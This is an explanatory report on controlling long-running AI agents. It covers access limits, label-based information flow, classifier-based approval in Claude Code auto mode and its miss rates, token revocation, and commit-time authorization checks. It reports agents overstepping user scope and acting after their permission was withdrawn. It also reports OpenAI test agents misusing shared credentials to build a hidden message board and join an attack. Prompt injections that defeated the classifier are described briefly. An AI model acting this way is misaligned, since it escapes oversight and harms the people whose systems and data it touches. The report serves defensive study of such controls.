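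SEAgent also clears its graph after each user request to avoid false alarms, and restores only the connections that matter for the next request. For the hospital agent, a whole night's maintenance could be a single request. The graph would then keep growing until morning, and one early read of patient data would block email for the rest of the night.

### Limits on totals

Labels and rules about the order of actions don't limit how much data an agent reads in total. Suppose the harness lets the hospital agent read up to 50 patient records per query. Overnight, the agent makes 3,000 queries of 25 records each. Every query is at half the limit, but together they return 75,000 records, which might cover every patient the hospital has.

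To prevent this, the harness has to keep a running total, as it does for the limit of twenty changes an hour described earlier. It allows a call *c* only if the amount already used in a period *W*, plus the cost of the new call, stays within a limit *L*:

*used(W) + cost(c) ≤ L*

Such a limit is a safety property, because nothing the agent does later can undo the excess. In Schneider's terms, it is a security automaton with the running total as part of its state. The cost can be anything the harness can count. The limits in this table are illustrations:

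| What the harness counts | One small call | What the calls could add up to | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records read | 25 records | 75,000 records in a night | 2,000 different patients a night |
| Money spent | A temporary server at $4 an hour | $1,120 for 20 servers left running for 14 hours | $50 a night |
| Machines changed | A new setting on one server | The same fault on all ten servers | Two servers until staff have checked them |
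| Deletions | One booking | 900 bookings in 15 minutes, at one a second | 20 an hour |

An hourly limit needs to be combined with a limit over a longer period, because an agent that reads 500 records an hour could read 7,000 in a 14-hour night and 49,000 in a week of such nights. If an hourly limit of 20 deletions resets on the hour, the agent can delete 20 bookings at 18:59 and another 20 at 19:00. Counting the deletions made in the previous sixty minutes at every call prevents this.

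Before running a call, the harness also has to determine how much of the allowance the call will use, but the number of records a query will return isn't known until it runs. The harness can require each query to include a maximum number of records and subtract that number from the allowance.

An hourly limit also needs reliable timestamps, which existing records may lack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study in which researchers replayed logs of agents' past work through a monitor. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

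Low limits also slow down legitimate work. If an import really does create 900 duplicates, an agent limited to 20 deletions an hour needs 45 hours to remove them. The hospital could have the agent stop at the limit and send staff the full list, so they can raise the limit for that one job.

In September 2026, Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for authorising agents and found that limits on accumulated access were the least satisfied. Eight families did not cover this requirement at all, and two covered it partially: information-flow control and tokens that record an action's history. Every other requirement had at least one family that did better than partial coverage. The ratings cover only the works in the review, so a suitable mechanism may exist elsewhere.

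Surapani and colleagues want a limit on what an agent can learn by combining sources, measured against what its task requires. The hospital agent might never read a diagnosis, yet a patient who visits the oncology day unit every second Tuesday for six months is probably having chemotherapy. The agent could infer this from about a dozen records, far too few to trigger any sensible limit on the number read. Surapani and colleagues conclude that limiting such inferences needs a new kind of reasoning about whole workflows, not just improvements to existing mechanisms.

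### When labels spread too far

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until they block useful work. Combined data takes on the restrictions of all its parts, and nothing removes them automatically. In Costa and colleagues' tests, adding label checks to an ordinary agent cut the share of Slack tasks it completed from 93.3% to 20.0%. The harness of a long-running agent also periodically condenses its conversation into a summary, and Shah and Kathrotia point out that one untrusted item can then make the whole summary untrusted. If the hospital agent read one patient's comment at 18:05, it might be unable to change any booking until morning.

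One response is to keep trusted and untrusted data apart. FIDES does this with variables. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising the two separately or tracking the source of each claim in a summary.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) offers another approach. Suppose an email from outside contains a list of ten jobs. Under FIDES's rules, an agent that reads it would need approval for each job. The paper's agent, Prudentia, can ask the user to vouch for the email once and then do all ten. It also tells the model which policies apply, so the model can avoid opening a variable without good reason. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES with no human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions overall.

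Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair. The agent with label checks must work entirely alone, but it is compared with an unprotected agent whose actions a careful company would have a person approve. When they counted the approvals each agent would need, even basic label checks reduced the number by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering task completion.

These replies weaken the objection but don't remove it. When a user vouches for an email, everything in it becomes trusted, including any hidden instruction the user missed, which affects every later action that depends on the email. Kolluri and colleagues counted human decisions in tests without attacks and assumed that the person would approve. They also chose not to offer the same shortcut for releasing secret data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

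The labels block more work when the agent's next step often depends on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but about 44% of its banking tasks, as ones where the sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads. Removing duplicate bookings is closer to the office tasks, since the agent mostly compares dates and numbers that the database produced. Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault from free text in a log is closer to the banking tasks, so the hospital can expect many refusals there.

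Labels can also be lost when an agent's software merges old memories to save space. In tests cited by Shah and Kathrotia, 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system produced merged memories that kept a claim but lost the restrictions that came with its source. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions this loss had caused.

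## Should a person or a second model approve risky actions?

Fixed rules leave some requests undecided. Suppose the hospital's agent finds a large table called "bookings_old" filling the disk and asks to delete it. The table may be left over from a finished repair, or it may be the only copy of last year's appointments. A rule that allowed or forbade all such deletions would be a poor one, because the right answer depends on what staff asked for and what the table contains.

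Traditionally, a person decides whether to approve a risky action. The harness pauses, shows the command and waits for a click. In 2026, several coding agents began using a second language model instead. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August made it the default for most Claude Code plans.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the order in which the Claude Code harness handles an action:

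1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow the action, deny it or require a person's answer. In auto mode it ignores allow rules broad enough to run any code, such as one covering every Python command.
2. It lets through most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, the second model that decides whether to block the action.

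The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. The harness withholds the agent's comments and the results of its tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's comments could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example if the agent claimed that the user had already agreed, and that most prompt injections arrive in tool results. If a web page contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier receives that attempt, which the user never requested, but not the page.

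The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts that appear only in the results. If the hospital agent asks to cancel booking 5512, the classifier has no record of the query that showed 5512 was a duplicate, so it can't tell whether the agent invented the number.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second, where the model reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's tests in March 2026, the second stage cut the share of ordinary calls wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreaches missed from 6.6% to 17%.

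After a refusal, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the work. Auto mode pauses after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, and a person has to answer the next request. In March the harness ended an unattended run at that limit, since nobody was there to answer, but Anthropic's current rules keep the action blocked and let the agent carry on. That would suit the hospital on most nights, since one refused repair wouldn't stop the rest, but it would also let a hijacked agent keep trying until morning.

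A user can lift many blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. The approval normally covers only that action, which avoids much of the risk of permissions that last longer than needed. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't touch oncology", and the classifier will treat them as reasons to block an action. But the harness may drop that message when it condenses a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

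### How carefully do people review commands?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

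The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the total stopped only from 937 to 943.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. However, each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving requests more quickly from the start.

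Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a mistake, whereas a developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a month's work. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the result is weak evidence about doubtful cases such as "bookings_old". The experiment does not give a rate of wrongful refusals, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

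People did much better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. They had few requests to answer, and each request described the action in plain language instead of computer code.

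For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model let routine actions through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that the participant had not requested. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might welcome an offer of insurance. Still, even if a model refers every risky action to a person, it prevents harm only when that person rejects the harmful ones.

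Anthropic's usage data suggest that many developers have stopped reviewing commands:

- Users approve 97% of permission prompts.
- A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.
- Another 43% of users, besides the 5% who allow any shell command, have rules that let interpreters such as Python run without a prompt, which amounts to much the same thing.

The 97% is the weakest evidence of the three, because most commands are probably safe and deserve approval. Such figures may also be a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't treat them as consent to the same decision in future.

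Even an alert reviewer may not get the facts they need from a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains.

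Asking a reviewer to approve more requests can even reduce safety, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found by modelling a reviewer who tires. For a rough illustration using the testers' rates, suppose 200 requests include ten dangerous ones, spread evenly. A reviewer who stops 17% of the dangerous requests among the first 50 and 5% of the later ones will stop 0.8 of the ten on average. If software sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest requests, including eight of the dangerous ones, the same reviewer will stop about 1.4 on average. Both figures are too low for a hospital, and with the shorter list, two dangerous requests run without review.

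Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and "serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

The way Anthropic selected the sessions makes this comparison hard to interpret. The comparison covered only sessions that the company's safety software had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Suppose each mode produced 60 harmful sessions, and the software flagged all of them along with many harmless ones, for a total of 1,000 flagged sessions in manual mode and 2,500 in auto mode. The rates of harmful sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the number was the same in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Auto mode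 may be safer, but this result doesn't establish it.

### What the classifier misses

The 17% miss rate from March comes from 52 overreaching actions by Claude Code in Anthropic employees' own sessions. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as having the user's consent. At the hospital, the classifier might treat "clean up after the import" as permission to delete "bookings_old".

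Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of them to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo kept others secret for a second test. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the secret set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

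Another commissioned test, by Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was still 0.09%. The models themselves resisted nearly every attack, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. In late August, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Johann Rehberger reported attacks that defeated auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

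Outside researchers have mostly studied vague instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 maintenance tasks with clear goals but unclear limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to remove old files without mentioning that some belong to a colleague. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks with newer software and also tested the automatic reviewers in Codex and in Qwen Code, a similar agent.

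| Test of automatic review | Unwanted actions let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real overreach, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate set of ordinary calls |
| Vague tasks, Claude Code, April (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 32% of the actions that the classifier reviewed |
| Vague tasks, Claude Code, November (Yang and colleagues) | 54% | 37% |
| Vague tasks, Qwen Code, November (Yang and colleagues) | 80% | 31% |
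| Vague tasks, Codex, November (Yang and colleagues) | 93% | 10% |

These rates are compatible because the tests used different kinds of case. Ji and colleagues describe theirs as a stress test, whereas Anthropic's examples came from ordinary work. Part of the 81% also comes from actions the classifier never reviewed. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project folder, which the harness allows without consulting the classifier. When the usual command for a job was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Allowing these edits unchecked breaks Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every access. But the classifier also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did review.

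Yang and colleagues found that the reviewers' poor results came mostly from missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the test, 132 broke a limit that was in neither the user's request nor the tool results. A careful person with the same information couldn't have known about these limits either.

The researchers then added a statement of the limits to each request, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to Alex and to one named project. When they resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, Qwen Code's from 80% to 20%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Claude Code's rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Switching to a stronger reviewing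 model brought no comparable gain.

The hospital may therefore gain more from an extra sentence in the agent's instructions than from a better classifier. However, the statements in the experiment were complete and correct because the researchers derived them from the answer key, and staff writing their own would leave things out.

The same experiment bears on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from the reviewer. Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same actions. Adding the tool results reduced misses from 9% to 2% when the limits were explicit, but didn't reduce them overall when the request was vague. A command to cancel a job, for example, may contain only the job's number, so the reviewer needs an earlier result to learn whose job it is. The experiment didn't include attacks on the reviewer, which Anthropic's design guards against, so it shows the drawback of withholding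 results but not the benefit.

Even a reviewer with clear limits and all the earlier results may not know what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard cleanup command that deletes only old build files in one project but also deletes the source code in another, because a line in a settings file was changed.

Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changed, and gives a reviewing model a short report. If the model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. In tests where an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and 62.7% with Anthropic's auto mode. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks with harmless tools. On a broader set of tasks, the rates of harm were 6.7% and 14.8% respectively. Wu and colleagues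 ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier and another company's model as the agent, so the figures don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. Caper can't undo effects outside the container, such as a sent email, so it runs commands without network access.

### Which decisions should go to a person?

One proposal is to have people approve plans instead of individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. The gap may overstate the difference in care, because many of the plan rejections could be about design rather than safety.

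A plan is also easier to judge than a line of code. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format for the user. But a person who approves a plan hasn't seen the commands that will carry it out, and the hospital agent can't plan its night's work until it has read the log.

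Plan approval therefore works better with a check on each step. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and start auto mode with one click, and the classifier then reviews the commands that follow. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that the plan should state which records the agent may touch and which it must leave alone. This would give the classifier limits it otherwise lacks, and the person would approve them while paying attention.

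Others would reserve human approval for actions that nobody can undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some outright. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Claude Code starts in manual mode by default in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

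This advice makes more sense if requests are rare and the reviewer knows the system. Otherwise it seems odd, given that people in one study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks every call by hand when a session involves production infrastructure. Anthropic published this account to promote the feature, and it includes no error rates. Neither the 1,053-tester study nor Yan's experiment tested experts making occasional decisions about their own systems, so the case for this kind of review rests mostly on judgement.

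Some experienced users supervise by watching the direction of the agent's work and stepping in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This method can't be used on the hospital's night shift because it requires someone to be watching.

The hospital could send the request about "bookings_old" to a database engineer and hold it until morning unless the disk is about to fill up. The request should include the number of records in the table, when a program last read it and whether a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise suggests showing in prompts whether an action can be reversed. An engineer who gets two such requests a week has a reasonable chance of reading them.

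For some harms, even a small miss rate is too high. If the hospital agent attempted ten dangerous actions in a year, and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 69%. Anthropic accepts that any defence based on probabilities will sometimes miss, and relies on sandboxes and network limits to cap the damage. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request also offers little protection if an attacker tricks the user into making the request.

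The programmer Simon Willison takes a similar view in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that a classifier is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points to the 11% it missed, asks for more independent tests, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Auto mode has "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside. These still depend on the classifier recognising that an action falls into one of the categories. If a database account has no permission to read phone numbers, an agent using it can't read them, whatever the classifier decides. The hospital should rely on limits of this kind to prevent an agent from publishing patient records or destroying the backups.

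Such limits also leave people with less to review. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. But fixed limits can't cover every case. If the agent's job includes freeing disk space, it needs a way to handle the "bookings_old" table at three in the morning. The hospital could let it move the table to cheaper storage and leave the deletion to the engineer.

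## How can access be withdrawn and damage undone during a task?

At 2:10 a.m. the hospital's agent starts a faulty repair script, which begins moving appointments to the wrong day. The harm depends on how soon somebody notices, how long the script keeps running after that, and how much of the damage staff can reverse. If the script makes *r* changes a second:

*wrong changes = r × (seconds until someone notices + seconds until the script stops)*

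At two changes a second, a fault that takes fifteen minutes to notice and another five to stop produces 2,400 wrong changes.

### Noticing trouble

Software can raise an alert when it detects unusual activity, such as a burst of changes or a run of refused requests, but it can take hours for someone to respond. An automatic limit pauses the work first, then alerts the engineer. If repair scripts normally change fewer than forty bookings an hour, and the database pauses them at a hundred, the faulty script stops after 50 seconds. The database has to count the changes because the harness checks only the call that starts the script.

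A lower threshold would stop the script sooner, but it would also interrupt useful repairs on a night with many genuine duplicates. Incomplete logs make false alarms more common. In the study of replayed agent logs described earlier, the monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Shah and Kathrotia attribute these false alarms to missing approvals and timestamps.

Staff then have to work out what happened. To reconstruct a night's work, the log needs to contain:

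- every tool call, with its exact arguments, result and time;
- the agent or helper that made the call, the person responsible, and the approval it relied on, including how often the agent has used that approval;
- the source of the information behind the call, such as a log line, a web page or an old memory;
- what the harness kept and dropped each time it condensed the conversation;
- what each helper received and returned;
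- the old value of every record that changed, so that staff can restore it.

A list of tool calls alone often doesn't show why an agent made an unwanted change. Suppose staff told the agent at six not to change endoscopy bookings, and the harness dropped that instruction when it condensed the conversation at midnight. The list would include the agent's changes to the bookings but not the lost instruction. This is a realistic risk, since Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which condensed conversations kept only 17% of users' constraints on average.

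Shah and Kathrotia introduced faults into 120 runs and tested how often they could trace a fault to the step that caused it using different kinds of log. They could trace 16.7% of the faults with a log of tool calls only, and 98.3% with records of everything that moved between the conversation, memory, tools and helpers. When those records left out the links from each piece of information to its source, the figure fell to 48.3%. They chose both the six types of fault and the contents of the logs, so faults in ordinary work may be harder to trace.

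The detailed records are small because they mostly contain identifiers and short codes that point to the full text elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia's action and observation records average 711 and 421 bytes, so one of each for 3,000 calls would take about 3.4 megabytes. Each record includes a code calculated from the previous record, which makes later edits or deletions detectable. The hospital still has to keep the log where the agent cannot write, since detecting a deletion does not restore the record.

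### Revoking a token

Revoking a permission or credential means withdrawing it before it expires. Many services cannot act on a revocation immediately because they check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without contacting the system that issued it. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that such a token can remain formally valid after the issuer has withdrawn the access behind it.

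The model in an agent usually needs several seconds to choose an action, but a script or a group of helpers can easily make two calls a second. The number of calls that can follow a revocation is at most that rate multiplied by the delay:

| How the service handles revocation | Longest delay | Further calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a one-hour token until it expires | 1 hour | 7,200 |
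| Accepts a five-minute token until it expires | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Waits for a notice that can take 15 minutes to arrive | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| Checks the current permission at every call | Almost none | Only calls that have already passed the check |

These are worst cases. If staff revoke access at a random point in a one-hour token's life, the agent can make 3,600 further calls on average. Short-lived tokens help only if the issuer refuses to renew them, since an agent's software normally requests a new token automatically.

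Short token lifetimes and constant checks both have drawbacks. An agent with five-minute tokens must renew them twelve times an hour, and an outage at the issuer soon stops its work. A check at every call adds traffic and can make the service depend on the issuer being available. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

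An alternative is to have the issuer notify services when something changes. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains widely used sign-in standards, approved a standard format for these notices. The specification is Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, and it covers "human or robotic users". Its events include:

- "session revoked", when an administrator or a policy ends a session;
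- "credential change", when someone creates, changes or revokes a password, certificate or other credential;
- "token claims change", when a fact stated in a token, such as the holder's role, is no longer correct;
- "risk level change", when the sender's assessment moves between low, medium and high.

Each message identifies who or what it concerns and can include the time and the reason. At the hospital, monitoring software could report the agent as high-risk, and the booking service could then refuse the agent's token.

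Microsoft uses the standard in Entra, its identity service. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra notifies services such as Exchange Online. The service checks the next token it receives against these notices, rejects it and sends the application back to Entra for a new one. Entra then reassesses the user and prompts them to sign in again. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but warns that a notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, and that changes to group membership and some access policies can take up to a day to take effect.

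Applications that support these notices can hold tokens for up to 28 hours instead of one. Microsoft argues that this does not weaken security, because events now end access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) is less sure that longer lifetimes are good. If a notice never reached the service, an agent making two calls a second could make 201,600 calls before a 28-hour token expired.

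Continuous access evaluation has narrower support for software than for people. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph and excludes "managed identities", a common type of account for programs in Microsoft's cloud. An administrator can also mark an application as compromised to cut off its tokens, but Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that this works only if the token contains a particular field. A hospital should therefore test revocation on the exact account its agent uses.

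Revoking one token doesn't disable other credentials the agent has found or close connections that are already open. In PostgreSQL, for example, disabling an account's login prevents new connections but leaves existing ones working. To stop the faulty script, the hospital also has to end the script's connection.

### Helpers, queues and scheduled jobs

After staff stop the main agent, other work it started can continue because the stop order reached only that agent's process. A helper runs as a separate process, perhaps with its own token. A queued job waits for another program, which may treat it as already approved. A scheduled task can later start a new agent that never received the stop order.

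A stop order can also fail within a single agent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six software frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, a tool could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. One cause is that the framework stops waiting for the tool but cannot interrupt it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same fault in its own harness. When a user cancelled a 30-second command, the harness immediately reported it as aborted, but the command ran to completion in all three trials.

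The five frameworks that can pause for approval before an action had a similar gap. Suppose the model requests two actions at once: deleting the table "bookings_old", which needs approval, and telling the clinics that the old records are gone. The framework holds the deletion but sends the message while the engineer is still deciding. When Khan ran real models on tasks designed to allow such combinations, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the gap did not matter.

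Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every action must pass before it takes effect. After a stop order, the gate rejects every action from the stopped run, whichever process sends it. The gate added about one millisecond to each change and prevented every failure Khan had measured. It cannot stop a script that has another route to the database.

A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking abilities. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that supposedly isolated agents used shared credentials to turn a software repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents had the same opportunity and built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

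Stopping everything would be more reliable, but it would also stop useful work. Zhan and colleagues compared the options in a simulated home service, where a planning agent had given an assistant a faulty schedule. When the alert came after the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output prevented none of the 13 faulty lamp commands that followed. Blocking every device prevented all 13, but it also stopped all 10 commands from an unrelated agent that was working correctly.

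Zhan and colleagues' system, Airlock, records which agent read what. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock traces everything that depends on it and blocks only those actions. In the home service, it prevented all 13 faulty commands and kept the 10 good ones. Cancelling queued commands would not have been enough, because agents had not yet issued most of the harmful ones when the alert came. In other test workflows, only 1 of 76 preventable actions was already queued at that point. Airlock relies on the alert to identify the right source and on agents to use only the channels it records.

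For the hospital, the simplest preparation is to give every helper, queued job and scheduled task the same task number as the agent that created it. Staff can then:

1. Tell the database and the network gateway to refuse new requests with that number.
2. Revoke the tokens of the agent and all its helpers.
3. Cancel queued jobs and disable scheduled ones, including any that would restart the agent.
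4. End running scripts and their database connections at a safe point.

The order matters because an agent that is still running could replace a job that staff have just cancelled. A program that takes work from a queue should also check the current permission before it acts, for example with the version numbers Shajari proposes.

### Checking authority when an effect becomes permanent

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, a general rule for this last check. Under the rule, a change may take effect only if one complete and current justification covers that exact change. The check happens at the commit point, the last moment at which the system can still withhold the change.

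A justification can have five parts:

| Part | What the check asks | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Is there a live approval for this exact change? | An engineer has approved cancelling booking 5512 |
| Premises | Are the facts behind the approval still true? | Its duplicate, booking 5511, is still active |
| Dependencies | Has everything that must come first finished? | The backup is complete |
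| Binding | Is the request the same as the approved change? | The request names 5512 and no other booking |
| Eligibility | May this run still act? | Staff have not stopped the repair |

Every change requires the grant and the binding, while the other parts depend on the type of change. Each fact comes directly from the service that owns it, so the agent cannot vouch for itself.

All the parts must also belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a ticket, a written request that changes version whenever somebody edits it:

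1. The owner gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which becomes version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for version 8, then revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3.

| | Is the approval live? | Does it match the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, it covers version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes, it covers version 8 |

A careless check tests separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches version 8. Both tests pass, even though no live approval covers the current version of the ticket. If the edit added an oncology booking to a list of cancellations, the agent could cancel that booking after the owner had withdrawn the only approval that covered it.

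In logical notation, where *J* is a justification, the difference is the order of two conditions:

*Careless check: for every part, there is some J that satisfies it*

*Commit-time authorization: there is some J that satisfies every part*

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, enforces this by having each service attach the justification's identifier to its fact. Facts with different identifiers cannot support the same change. If one approval is revoked, the change can still go ahead if another complete justification exists.

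As with the duplicate bookings described earlier, the database has to check the approval and make the change in one indivisible step. This is harder when a separate service holds the approvals. That service then issues a single-use reservation for the exact change, and the database uses it up while making the change. A reservation can remain valid after the approval is revoked, until it expires, but unlike a general token, it permits only one change.

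### Evidence for the commit-time check

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults, since fixed, in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In five, an approval remained usable after something relevant had changed, as when someone rewrote a script after the user approved it. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running an approved command on a different machine. Checking again later would have fixed those twelve only if the check compared the approval with the exact action. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection does not show how common such faults are. None of the faults involved combining two approvals, which Santos-Grueiro demonstrated only in constructed cases.

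Another experiment tested whether models notice that they have lost permission. The instructions stated that a change was allowed only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change, out of 36 unless stated:

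| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. A timely notice was very effective with the three strongest models. A status tool helped much less, because most models often did not use it after the change. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it in 34 of 36 runs.

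A notice also has to arrive while the model can still react. In a test with LangChain, a popular agent framework, the facts changed after the model made a request but before it was executed. The model had no turn in between, and all 28 affected changes went through without the commit-time check, while none did with it.

The coding tasks, which were closer to ordinary work, asked agents to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it. After the agent had read its permission to publish to the live system, the experiment withdrew that permission. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet still published to the live system in all 12 runs when the check covered the code's version but not the approval, and in none with the full check.

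Those totals follow from the design, since only one of the two systems checked the approval. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 runs, they published to a test system, which had its own approval and which the instructions named as the alternative. In the remaining run, they stopped. All 12 authorised publications also succeeded with the check in place. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished these tasks under any condition, so their results provide little evidence about the check.

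CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the approval step compared with a simpler check of the same facts. The whole process, including the reservation and the change, took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Even if all 3,000 of the hospital agent's nightly calls went through this process, they would take under three minutes in total.

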